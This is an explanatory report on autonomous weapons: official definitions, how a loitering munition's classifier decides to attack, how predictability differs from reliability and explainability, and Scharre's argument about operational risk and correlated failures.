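# Predictability and situational awareness in the use of autonomous weapons

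## What autonomous weapons are and how they are used

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks (or "engages", in military terms) targets without further human action. Identifying a target means working out what kind of object it is, and selecting it means choosing that object over others. People decide to send the weapon and limit what it may attack, but they do not choose the particular object it hits or when it does so. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, including guns that shoot down incoming missiles and, under a broad definition, landmines. Some newer ones fly, search a wide area and recognise targets using software trained on example images.

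### Official definitions

Most writers quote the definition in the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a policy directive that the department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". This includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can override but which need no further input to attack (DefenseScoop, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision changed "human operator" to "operator", but the new text defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference.

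The directive also has a category of semi-autonomous weapons, which can attack only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. It does not ban autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) says that officials often cite an American rule requiring a human "in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, but that no such rule exists. According to the Department of Defense's summary, the directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In mid-2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) still quoted the 2023 wording in November. The paper calls this wording the "standard view" and finds that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and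 Human Rights Watch, which both want new limits on these weapons, share it in substance.

At the United Nations, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) has worked on a text under a treaty on conventional weapons. The group's *Rolling text* of 18 December (GGE on LAWS, 2025) describes such a system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention ..." while it performs those tasks.

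Both definitions refer to selecting and attacking targets, but the UN wording adds identifying them. The UN text also refers to a combination of components, where the US directive refers to a weapon system, so a computer or sensor some distance from the warhead can more easily count as part of the weapon. Only the directive mentions supervised weapons by name, though a weapon that *can* act without intervention would seem to meet the UN wording even if somebody is watching it. The UN text is clearer that a weapon still counts if a human operator set the parameters of its targets, or if its users employ it only to damage objects or to injure people.

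The group has since replaced that wording in a final report, adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examines the changes. Components now need only be "operating together", and the attack must be one "that results in loss of life". The looser link between components could matter a good deal for weapons that draw on outside data. For example, a military weather station may help a missile battery that could fire without it. The old requirement of functional integration excluded the station, but under the new wording, a sensor that can merely contribute to finding targets might count as part of an autonomous weapon. Lundgren and Wood also object to the phrase about loss of life, because even a weapon built only to destroy equipment can cause deaths when debris from its target falls on an inhabited area.

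The group's chair put two understandings on record, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. First, whether a system meets the definition depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. Second, a particular formation that the attackers have chosen themselves differs from a class of targets within which the system chooses what to attack. A weapon that searches within a class meets the definition. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that the 128 states at a review conference agreed in November 2026 to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years. Whether it will be binding remains undecided, which CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel.

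### One attack by a loitering munition

A loitering munition is an armed drone that waits over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose a brigade sends one to look for self-propelled howitzers (heavy guns on tracked vehicles), and the munition has no data link to its user once in the air. The figures that follow are illustrative.

Before launch, the user sets the target type to "self-propelled howitzer", the search area to a box six kilometres by five, and the search time to forty minutes. The munition has one warhead, so it can make only one attack. The GGE on LAWS listed the same four things to restrict (target types, duration, area and number of engagements) so that users can anticipate the effects. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a study for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, reports that some existing weapons make the user enter limits for every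 mission, while others come with several pre-programmed modes. Entering the limits each time at least forces the user to think about what the mission needs. Before launch, the user knows the limits and has whatever intelligence has reached the brigade, such as drone photographs from half an hour earlier, but does not know whether a howitzer is still in the box, or who and what else is there now.

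The munition takes ten minutes to fly to the box and then searches for up to forty minutes. At 100 kilometres an hour, with a camera that covers a strip 300 metres wide, it scans half a square kilometre a minute, or 20 square kilometres in forty minutes. The box covers 30 square kilometres, so at least a third of it will go unsearched. Unless the munition follows a fixed track, the user cannot tell which part. Any strike will come between ten and fifty minutes after launch, when the photographs are forty to eighty minutes old.

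When an object stands out from the ground, software cuts that patch out of the camera image and runs it through a classifier, a mathematical function that turns pixel values into a score for each category on a list. The function contains many adjustable numbers, often millions. Developers train it on pictures that people have labelled, using a program that repeatedly adjusts these numbers so that the correct category tends to get the highest score. Nobody writes a rule for what a howitzer looks like, so the classifier relies on whatever patterns separated the categories in the training pictures, which may not be the ones a gunner would look for.

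To produce a confidence score, the software commonly converts the raw numbers into shares that add up to one. If the raw number for category *i* is *z<sub>i</sub>*, its share is *e<sup>z<sub>i</sub></sup>* divided by the sum of *e<sup>z<sub>j</sub></sup>* over all categories *j*. For example, if the patch gets 4 for howitzer, 2 for lorry and 1 for farm machine, the exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7. The confidence for "howitzer" is then 54.6 / 64.7, or about 0.84. The munition would dive if the attack threshold were 0.8 but fly on if it were 0.9. Raising the threshold prevents some attacks on wrong objects, but also some on real howitzers.

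A confidence of 0.84 means an 84 per cent chance that the object is a howitzer only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 84 in every hundred patches scoring around 0.84 do show howitzers. Developers have to check this against labelled pictures, and the check holds only for similar pictures. Subtracting ten from each raw number would make the evidence for every category weak but leave the confidence at 0.84, because the shares depend only on the differences between the raw numbers. The classifier also has to assign a school bus to one of its categories, even if none of them is for buses. The score covers only the kind of object, so a howitzer that its crew has abandoned, or one next to an occupied farmhouse, can score as high as one in action.

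During this process, the user may know the list of categories, the threshold and how the classifier performed in tests, but does not know what is in front of the camera or what score it received.

When a patch passes the threshold, the munition dives. If several pass, a rule in the software determines which one it attacks, perhaps the first it found or the one with the highest score. The user learns of the strike afterwards, from another drone or from troops nearby, and may never find out what the classifier labelled a howitzer. Kayser and Pletsch attribute this to the basic design. Sensor input triggers the attack, so the user cannot know exactly where or when it will happen, or what the target will be. With a working data link, the weapon would be operator-supervised if the user could watch the video and call off the dive, and semi-autonomous if it could not dive without the user's approval.

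### Three kinds of weapon, and where they are in use

Some autonomous weapons leave their users knowing much less than others do. The Goalkeeper and the Phalanx are rapid-firing guns, common on warships, that defend a ship or a base against incoming missiles and shells. They detect and fire by themselves, so they meet the American definition, yet they have caused far less legal and ethical worry than newer weapons. Kayser and Pletsch give three reasons. The gun stays in one position (which on a warship must mean a fixed place on the ship), so its users know roughly where it will apply force. They are beside it, so they notice when the situation changes and can adjust the gun or switch it off. Its targets, projectiles in the sky, are also simple to describe. Lundgren and Wood point out that missile interceptors of this general type have been in service for decades.

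Some drones home on a target that a person has picked out on video, such as a particular vehicle. The drone steers itself for the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) calls this "last mile targeting" and treats it separately from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement. The user knows which object the drone is meant to hit, and roughly when, but not whether the drone will stay locked on to it or whether anyone will walk up to it in the final seconds. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 worked this way, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in Just Security. The quadcopters that Ukraine used to strike airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025 worked in much the same way. Operators chose the final target groups on their screens,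 and the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal. They could also identify and prioritise targets with onboard computer vision, which goes somewhat beyond homing.

Munitions that search an area for targets on their own leave their users with the least information. Israel's Harpy has searched for radar transmitters since the early 1990s, though a radar emission is a narrower thing to look for than the appearance of a vehicle. The main recent example is Russia's V2U. Just Security reports that Russia deployed it in February 2025, and that it can carry out a whole attack without an operator, even where jamming prevents radio control. The description of it as autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, and the account of its AI is second-hand. The evidence for an older case, in Libya, is weaker still. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of autonomous weapons there,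 including the Turkish Kargu-2, and some analysts concluded that the drone had attacked retreating forces by itself. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes that.

Classifying these weapons is difficult partly because some can attack without human input but are not used that way. The Altius drones of the American company Anduril can find and track targets and could apparently complete an attack alone, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator makes the final decision. Just Security therefore counts them as semi-autonomous in practice, since on its reading of the directive a weapon must be both able and authorised to select targets. Under the UN chair's reading, which considers only capability, the same drones would probably count as autonomous. Just Security found no reports that the United States fields fully autonomous offensive weapons, but also no official statement that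 it does not. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported in September that countries are already developing and using weapons that can select and attack targets without human input. The V2U and the Harpy show that such weapons exist, but it is much harder to establish from public sources how often they are used without human input.

A weapon can also change from one kind to another during a mission. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, which reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to take cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, an attack on targets that people chose has become a search for targets, and the commander who approved it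 knows much less about what the drones will hit.

Two claims about autonomous weapons have wide support. The first is that people can use such a weapon safely and effectively only if they can predict what it will do. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defended draft UN provisions to this effect, including a ban on use where nobody can anticipate and limit the effects, and a requirement that the identification, selection and attack functions be "adequately predictable and reliable". The second is that live information about the surroundings supplies the predictability that the weapon by itself lacks. The crew beside a Phalanx can see the sky it fires into and can switch it off. Supporters expect live sensor data and intelligence to put a user in a similar position when the munition is searching an area of fields and villages many kilometres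 away.

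## What it means for a weapon to be predictable

A weapon's predictability is how well a given person, with given information, can foresee what it will do and what will result. The definition includes the person and the information because the same strike can surprise infantry near the target but be what the user expected, having set the search box. Predictability also depends on which of several things the person has to foresee.

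### Actions, performance and effects

The user of the munition that hunts for howitzers might want to predict its individual actions: the track it will fly, what it will dive at and when. A less demanding user might only want to know whether it will perform correctly, which here means that if it attacks anything, it attacks a howitzer. A user might also want to predict the effects of an attack, such as whether the gun stops firing and whether the blast kills anyone in the farmhouse next to it. Someone who cannot predict which of five howitzers the munition will pick may still be nearly certain that it will pick a howitzer. Even a munition that performs correctly can have unforeseen effects, such as killing a family that nobody knew was in the farmhouse.

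*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), makes similar distinctions. It gives the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels by itself, in a passage quoted in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024). The drone may be exceptionally reliable, but its operators cannot know exactly what it will do because they do not know what it will encounter in the tunnels. Holland Michel calls this operational unpredictability and holds that every autonomous system has some of it by design.

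Wood, a philosopher, accepts this but thinks it proves little, because the same is true of soldiers sent into the tunnels and even of a simple program that always gives the same output for the same input. Wood's test is whether people can predict what a system will do in a particular situation. That is a fair test of the machine, but the user also needs to know what situation the machine will encounter. Someone who knows exactly how the munition's classifier treats school buses still cannot foresee an attack on one without knowing that there is a bus in the box.

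A system's performance is usually easier to foresee than its actions. Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, point out that passengers in a self-driving car do not need to know every turn in advance, only whether they will arrive safely. This applies only partly to weapons, because safe arrival is most of what passengers care about, whereas a weapon can hit the correct target and still harm bystanders. To foresee a strike's effects, the user also needs to know about the warhead, the buildings and the people nearby.

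A user who cannot predict what a weapon will do can at least put an upper limit on its effects. The munition, for example, has a single warhead and cannot destroy a village. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, note that hardware and software limit what an unpredictable machine can do, and that a highly unpredictable weapon with negligible impact might be acceptable under some conditions.

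### How predictability differs from reliability and explainability

Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, a report for the Alan Turing Institute, define predictability as the degree to which people can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" They include incorrect outcomes as well as correct ones, and they want the answer at the time of deployment. Both points help to separate predictability from reliability and explainability, which writers often group with it. For example, *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on military AI, treats all three as dimensions of transparency.

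Reliability is how often a weapon does what it is meant to do under stated conditions. An unreliable weapon can still be predictable. A gun with misaligned sights may always miss by two metres to the left, but a gunner who has noticed the pattern can foresee each miss and correct for it. A reliable weapon can also be unpredictable. A munition may succeed in nineteen launches out of twenty, so its users can plan for the failure rate, but they cannot tell which launch will fail. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021) describes failures of this kind as both inevitable and impossible to anticipate.

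Explainability is how far people can find out why a system produced a given output. They usually find out afterwards, whereas a prediction has to come first. Taddeo and colleagues observe that an outcome can follow logically from the way a system works and still have been unforeseeable at deployment. For example, engineers might establish from a munition's logs that it attacked a water tank on a trailer because a long pipe on top looked like a gun barrel. This could fully explain the attack, even though nobody would have predicted it.

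Some systems are easy to explain, but it is hard to predict when they will be right. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a program that sends every customer complaint to the same department. Anyone can understand the program and say what it will do next, but to predict when it will be right, a person has to work out where each complaint belongs, which is the job the program was meant to do. Similarly, users of a munition that dived at every vehicle it detected would know how it reacts to a vehicle, but they could foresee its mistakes only by knowing which vehicles it would encounter.

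Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), summarising the institute's research in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, conclude that predictability is neither static nor universally measurable, since it varies with the user's capacity to understand the system and with the surroundings. A single figure on a data sheet therefore cannot show how predictable a weapon is. In *Mystery Machines*, which announced the 2020 study, UNIDIR also said that there was too little clarity about how to measure or enforce an appropriate level of predictability.

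### A formula for unpredictability

Zhou and colleagues offer a measure that takes account of the person and the information. They imagine forecasters of some permitted kind, each of whom predicts how every use of a system will turn out. The unpredictability of the system, *Q*, is the average error of the best of these forecasters:

*Q*(*p*, *E*, *F<sub>b</sub>*) = min<sub>*p̂* ∈ *F<sub>b</sub>*</sub> Mean[ *S*( *p̂*(*V* | *i*, *s*, *u*), *v* ) ]

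Applied to weapons, the symbols mean the following:

- *i* is an instance (one attack), *s* is the system (the weapon) and *u* is the user. *E* is the whole mix of attacks, weapons and users under study, and the mean runs over that mix.
- *V* is validity, a number for how well an attack turns out. In the simplest case it is 1 for a correct attack and 0 for a wrong one. The small *v* is the value in one particular attack.
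- *p* is the true probability of each value of *V*, given the attack, the weapon and the user. *p̂* is a forecaster's estimate of it.
- *S* is a scoring rule, which turns a forecast and an outcome into an error.
- *F<sub>b</sub>* is the class of permitted forecasters. The budget *b* limits what they have to work with, such as data, computing power or the number of facts they may use.

Whoever defines *V* chooses which outcomes are to be predicted. *V* could record whether the munition dived at the nearest vehicle, whether it hit a howitzer or whether it killed a civilian, and the same weapon would have a different *Q* under each definition.

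A common choice for *S* is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). If the forecast is 0.7, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 after a success and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 after a failure. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. The Brier score is "strictly proper", which means that forecasters get their lowest expected score only by stating the true probability. But even a forecaster who knows the true probability cannot always score zero. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The best forecast for heads is 0.7, and its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

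*Predictability and situational awareness in the use of autonomous weapons* uses six imaginary self-driving cars to show why the class of forecasters matters. Each car succeeds in 62.5 per cent of conditions. One car's failures depend on how winding the road is, so a forecaster who knows only that can predict them well. Other cars' failures depend on both bends and fog, so a forecaster needs to know about both. For the last two cars, a simple formula using both facts is little help. The average success rate would not distinguish between the six cars.

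### Two weapons compared

Suppose weapon A attacks correctly 90 per cent of the time and its errors are random. The best forecast for every attack is 0.9, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.9 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09.

Weapon B always attacks correctly in open ground, where four fifths of its attacks take place, and always fails elsewhere, so it is right 80 per cent of the time. A user who knows the terrain forecasts 1 in open ground and 0 elsewhere, makes no errors and scores 0. B is therefore more predictable than A, although it is less reliable. The user can also make B reliable by attacking only in open ground, an option that does not exist for A.

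This depends on the user knowing the terrain. A user who knows only that B succeeds 80 per cent of the time can do no better than forecast 0.8, which scores 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. To that user, B is less predictable than A as well as less reliable. Most users are between these two cases, because they have a report on the terrain that may be wrong.

| What the user knows | Score for A | Score for B |
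|---|---|---|
| Only the weapon's success rate | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| The success rate, and a terrain report that is right 90% of the time | 0.09 | 0.075 |
| The terrain | 0.09 | 0 |

The middle row assumes that the user allows for errors in the report. After a report of open ground, for instance, the right forecast for B is about 0.97, not 1. A user who believes the report completely scores 0.10, which is worse than the score for A. Even when the user allows for errors, the report has to be right about 87 per cent of the time before B becomes as predictable as A.

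The relevant terrain is the terrain at the place and time of the attack. Although a map will still be accurate after forty minutes, a howitzer crew can drive from a field into a wood in five minutes. A user who knew at launch that the target was in the open may be back to a forecast of 0.8 or worse by the time the weapon dives.

Statisticians call uncertainty reducible, or epistemic, if more knowledge could remove it, and irreducible, or aleatoric, if it would remain whatever anyone knew. B's score of 0.16 is entirely reducible, while A's 0.09 is irreducible only because the example assumes random errors. The two are harder to distinguish in a real weapon. A classifier of the kind in the munition would normally produce identical scores from identical pixels, so someone with the exact camera image and a copy of the software could forecast errors that look random to everyone else. The user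 has no access to that image before launch, so in practice whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which information can reach the user in time.

Knowing the conditions does improve forecasts outside such made-up examples. Zhou and colleagues report results from a competition in which software agents had to find their way to rewards. Forecasts based on the overall success rate scored 0.248 (lower is better), hardly better than always saying 50 per cent. Using each agent's own success rate lowered the score to 0.176. Adding the reward's size, distance and position lowered it to 0.154, and adding every other known feature lowered it only to 0.148. Some of the more successful agents were much less predictable than weaker ones, as with A and B.

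*Q* describes the best forecaster in the class, but the soldier who launches the weapon may be much worse, so a weapon can be predictable in principle without being predictable to its crew. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which ordinary people predicted when an AI system would succeed. Their forecasts scored about 0.25, compared with 0.15 for a well-calibrated forecaster (lower is better). The participants judged the system as they would a person, so one mistake on a question they thought easy made them distrust it generally. Weapon crews have more training than people in an online experiment and may do better.

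The Brier score has two weaknesses as a measure of a weapon's predictability. First, very reliable weapons get good scores even when their failures are unpredictable. A weapon that is right 999 times in 1,000 scores about 0.001 even if nobody can predict which attack will go wrong. Comparing the score with that of someone who knows only the success rate helps. On this comparison, knowing the terrain removes all of the error for B and none of it for A. Second, when *V* can only be 1 or 0, a strike on an empty lorry and a strike on a full school bus count as the same mistake. A user who cares about the difference has to define *V* to reflect it.

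### The operating envelope

A weapon that always fails is perfectly predictable, since a forecast of 0 is always right, so predictability cannot be the only requirement. Zhou and colleagues also require good performance. Their "validity envelope", which this report calls the operating envelope, is the largest part of *E* for which the forecaster's estimate of expected validity is at least *ω* and the expected prediction error is at most *σ*.

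With *ω* at 0.95 and *σ* at 0.05, B's envelope includes all open ground, where its validity is 1 and the error is 0. A has no envelope, because no known condition raises it above 90 per cent. If the user relaxes the thresholds to 0.9 and 0.1, A qualifies everywhere. Setting the thresholds means deciding how much risk is acceptable, which the formula does not determine.

Because both conditions in the definition apply to averages, the *largest* qualifying set for B includes some attacks outside open ground. Of every 100 attacks, 80 are in the open and succeed. Adding four that are certain to fail leaves 80 correct out of 84, which is still above 95 per cent, and the prediction error is still zero because the user knows that those four will fail. No sensible commander would want those four in the envelope. Zhou and colleagues also describe a better rule for weapons, which sets a minimum probability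 of success for each set of conditions separately and rejects any that fall below it. They report a trial of such a rule with GPT-3, an early language model, on tasks of tidying up data. Rejecting every task with a predicted chance of success under 1 per cent avoided 46 per cent of the failures and lost 1.5 per cent of the correct answers. A weapon would need a far higher threshold than 1 per cent, so its users would have to give up many more attacks that would have succeeded.

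The timing of the forecast matters too. Zhou and colleagues distinguish forecasts made before a system runs from checks on its output before anyone acts on it, and the checks are generally easier. In the GPT-3 trial, the model's own confidence predicted its success slightly better than a separate forecasting program did, but it was available only after the model had run. The howitzer munition's confidence score likewise comes too late for a user without a data link, who has to judge before launch whether the conditions the weapon will meet fall within the envelope.

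### Whether a predictable weapon needs an explanation

If users can foresee well enough what a weapon will do, perhaps they do not need to know why it does it. Wood defends a version of this view. Many older autonomous weapons, such as missiles that home on radar signals, contain no AI to explain. Soldiers learn in training when such a weapon works and when it does not, without having to become engineers.

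Wood also considers weapons whose software is too complex for anyone to follow. If nobody supervises the weapon in flight, nobody can read an explanation during the attack. An explanation given before launch would have to cover everything that might affect the weapon's choices, including the angle of approach, the temperature and the light, so it would be either too long to use or incomplete.

A supervisor with a working data link could read an explanation and stop the attack, but Wood doubts that this would work well, partly because explanations can mislead. Wood cites a case from Rudin, in which an image program produced heatmaps highlighting the areas of a picture that influenced its answer. For a photograph of a dog, the heatmap of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the one for "transverse flute". Anyone who saw only the husky heatmap would probably have found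 it reassuring. Fuller explanations take longer to read than combat allows. Wood also worries that armies will treat explanations as a substitute for training on the particular weapon.

Wood's alternative is to base prediction on familiarity. A dog handler cannot see into a dog's mind, yet predicts that dog better than an animal psychologist who can explain how dogs behave in general. Wood's own dog sniffs in at least six ways, which its owners can tell apart but could hardly convey to a stranger in writing. On this view, armies should give each complex weapon, or small group of them, a dedicated handler who has trained with it from early on.

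The analogy is weakest for munitions without a data link, because a handler can watch the dog and read its behaviour, while the munition's user sees nothing after launch. Each munition also flies only once, so nobody can learn how a particular one behaves. But every copy runs the same software, so a user can learn from hundreds of earlier flights by other copies, which no dog handler can do. A software update may make those lessons out of date. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, note that developers sometimes retrain systems within weeks or months, before anyone can fully review the previous version.

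The same paper contains a good argument against relying on familiarity alone. Users of an opaque weapon may not know which mistakes it could make, or why, so they cannot set limits to prevent them. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives the example of a camera that mistakes trees for civilians, which soldiers can look out for if tests have shown the error. But if an infrared sensor takes a cluster of radiators for people, and this never happened in testing, they have no reason to suspect anything until after the shooting. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues more generally that opacity makes it prohibitively difficult to predict how large neural networks will react across varied scenarios. Wood and Rebera's remedy is users' trained judgement and intuition. Good judgement may well make users more cautious in unfamiliar surroundings,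 but it will not reveal that a sensor mistakes radiators for people.

Weapon B is a case where an explanation would help. Suppose its testers worked only on sunny days and concluded that it always succeeds in open ground. Engineers then discover that it recognises vehicles largely by the shadows they cast on flat land. The test record gives no reason to avoid launching it over a field on an overcast day, but anyone who knew about the shadows would expect it to fail. Past performance is a good guide to similar conditions, and an explanation helps people judge what will happen in different ones. The soldier does not necessarily need to know the explanation, as long as the people who write the weapon's operating limits do. Wood could accept this, having argued that explanations are valuable in design and troubleshooting.

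Explanations also matter after an attack, when, according to Spazian and colleagues, people need to understand why the system behaved as it did and whether those responsible could reasonably have anticipated the effects. The British campaign group Article 36, in *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, proposes a legal requirement for weapons to be explicable. This would prohibit some kinds of system outright, and make it easier to scrutinise new weapons and judge how people had used the permitted ones. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, go further and make explanation the starting point for trust. Blanchard and colleagues note that the ICRC has also asked for weapons whose effects people can sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

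Wood's argument is about the soldier using the weapon, so it does not address these demands. A weapon that is right 999 times in 1,000 may be predictable enough for its user, who can plan on success. But after the one failure, investigators have to find out whether a faulty sensor, a gap in the training images or a careless user was to blame, and whether other copies of the weapon will fail in the same way, which they cannot work out from the success rate.

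## Why predictability is said to decide military success

Lawyers and investigators want weapons to be predictable, but there is also a purely military argument for it. Armed forces succeed by producing effects at the right time and place. Staff officers cannot plan with a weapon whose behaviour they cannot foresee, and troops will not trust it. Copies of a weapon also share software, so one fault can appear in all of them before anyone intervenes. A force that relies on unpredictable weapons is therefore likely to waste attacks and hit its own side.

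### Coordination and trust

Suppose a brigade wants its infantry to cross a valley at 06:00, and an enemy howitzer can shell the valley. At 05:10 the brigade launches the munition from the earlier example. It flies for ten minutes and searches for up to forty, so it will have attacked or stopped searching by 06:00. Until then the infantry's vehicles have to stay out of the search box, since the classifier might mistake one of them for a howitzer. The planners can manage without knowing when the munition will dive or at which gun, but they need to know that it will stay inside the box and stop searching on time, and roughly how likely it is to succeed. If the chance is only 40 per cent, they will want artillery ready as well.

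If the munition might stray from the box or go on searching after 06:00, the infantry has to wait or take the risk. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for CNAS, Scharre (2016) notes that a weapon in this state can disrupt operations without attacking anything it shouldn't. Scharre compares the weapon to a "mad guard dog" that no longer obeys commands, and its effect to that of an accidental minefield. Coordination therefore depends on predictability, mainly of a weapon's limits and its chance of success.

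The evidence on trust is less clear. At the UN expert group's session that ended on 4 September 2026, Ukraine argued that any responsible user or commander must want a weapon to be reliable and predictable. It called the draft requirement ordinary common sense, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Britain, Australia and Singapore wanted "sufficiently" or "adequately" added before "predictable", and Australia explained that a system has to be predictable enough to inform human judgement. In practice, troops do not always demand that much. The US Army put its Patriot air-defence batteries on standby after one shot down a friendly aircraft in 2003, but Scharre reports that army investigators also criticised Patriot crews for trusting the system without question. Troops may begin to mistrust a weapon only after its first accident.

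### Scharre on operational risk

Scharre's report leaves law and ethics aside and compares the risk of using an autonomous weapon with that of using a similar weapon that needs a person's approval for each attack. It assumes that the autonomous weapon works properly in most conditions. Scharre argues that to control a system nobody supervises live, operators have to predict how it will behave in its surroundings, including when it will fail, so that they use it only where it works. They also have to be able to correct it when it does something they did not intend. The risk consists of both the probability of losing control and the harm that would follow.

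Scharre uses "damage potential" for the harm that a failing system can do before anyone corrects it. It grows with the size of the warhead, the amount of ammunition, the speed and range of the weapon, and the time before somebody can intervene. Scharre's four examples of radar-seeking weapons, two real and two hypothetical, differ in damage potential even though all four could use the same seeker and so make the same mistake of homing in on a friendly or civilian object.

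The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has picked, so even with a faulty seeker it can hit only something near that radar. The Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, which gives it far more chances to find a wrong object, though it can destroy only one. Scharre imagines a drone that carries several missiles and needs a person to approve each target. It might make one bad strike before the person noticed and stopped it. Without the approval, the same drone could stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking wrong objects until it ran out of missiles.

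A software flaw in one weapon is probably in every copy, so the harm multiplies if an army uses many of them. When eight American F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down because of a flaw that testing had not revealed. People also kill their own side by mistake, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make precisely the same mistake. With autonomous weapons, Scharre fears "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of them turn on friendly forces. An enemy who discovered the flaw could trigger it deliberately.

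Better testing reduces this risk, but Scharre doubts that testing can eliminate it. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", according to which some unforeseen interaction will eventually cause a failure in any system with many parts that affect each other quickly. Even if a type of weapon had only a one in 10,000 chance of hitting a friendly unit each time it came near one, it would hit about a hundred in a campaign with a million such encounters.

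Being able to intervene does not help much if operators do not understand what is going wrong. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators took two hours and twenty minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open. Events may also move too fast for anyone to react. Automated trading at least worsened the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent in minutes. Regulators responded with automatic halts to trading, but there is no regulator to impose similar halts on warring armies.

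Scharre concludes that armies should keep a person approving targets wherever communications allow it, and that only a very strong military need could justify doing without one. The argument is most convincing for weapons that carry many shots or that an army launches in large numbers. A brigade that sends one munition at a time and checks each result can stop after the first bad one, but a brigade that launches two hundred at once is committed to all of them. However, Scharre wrote when few autonomous weapons existed and relied largely on comparisons with power stations, stock markets and air defences. These comparisons show that a mass failure is possible but don't establish how likely it is, and Scharre warns against trusting any estimate of that likelihood.

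### Why failures that occur together matter

Suppose five drones attack a radar, and each has a 40 per cent chance of hitting it. If their failures are independent, meaning that one drone's miss does not change the chance that another misses, the chance that all five miss is 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or about 8 per cent, so the chance of at least one hit is about 92 per cent. But the same thing may defeat every drone, such as a camouflage net that hides the radar from the classifier they share. The drones then succeed or fail together, and the chance of a hit stays at 40 per cent however many the commander sends.

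Real drones probably fall in between. Suppose the enemy uses the net half the time, and each drone has a 0.7 chance of hitting without it and a 0.1 chance with it. The average is still 0.4, but the chance of at least one hit is 99.8 per cent without the net and 41 per cent with it, or 70 per cent overall.

| How the failures are linked | At least one hit | All five hit |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 92% | 1% |
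| Partly shared (the net) | 70% | 8% |
| Fully shared | 40% | 40% |

On average, two drones hit in every row. Testers who flew the drones one at a time in the same mix of conditions would record a 40 per cent hit rate in all three cases and might not notice the difference. The commander would notice it, because with the net in use half the time, 18 drones would be needed to match the five independent ones.

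A shared failure does much less damage if the commander can predict it. A commander who knows whether the net is up can use artillery when it is up and send five drones when it is down, with near certainty of a hit. Without that knowledge, the commander has to send far more drones each time or accept that three attacks in ten will achieve nothing.

The same arithmetic applies to attacks on friendly troops. If an army launches 1,000 munitions and each has a one in 1,000 chance of attacking its own side, it should expect one such attack on average. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. If the munitions either all fail together or not at all, there is a one in 1,000 chance that all 1,000 attack friendly troops.

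### Objections to the argument

One objection is that commanders already delegate to soldiers, whose behaviour is also hard to foresee, so it may be unfair to expect machines to be more predictable. Wood made a similar point about soldiers sent into a tunnel. Scharre accepts that people make mistakes and sometimes commit atrocities, but argues that they can also recognise when something makes no sense. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Scharre writes that an autonomous system in Petrov's place would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do.

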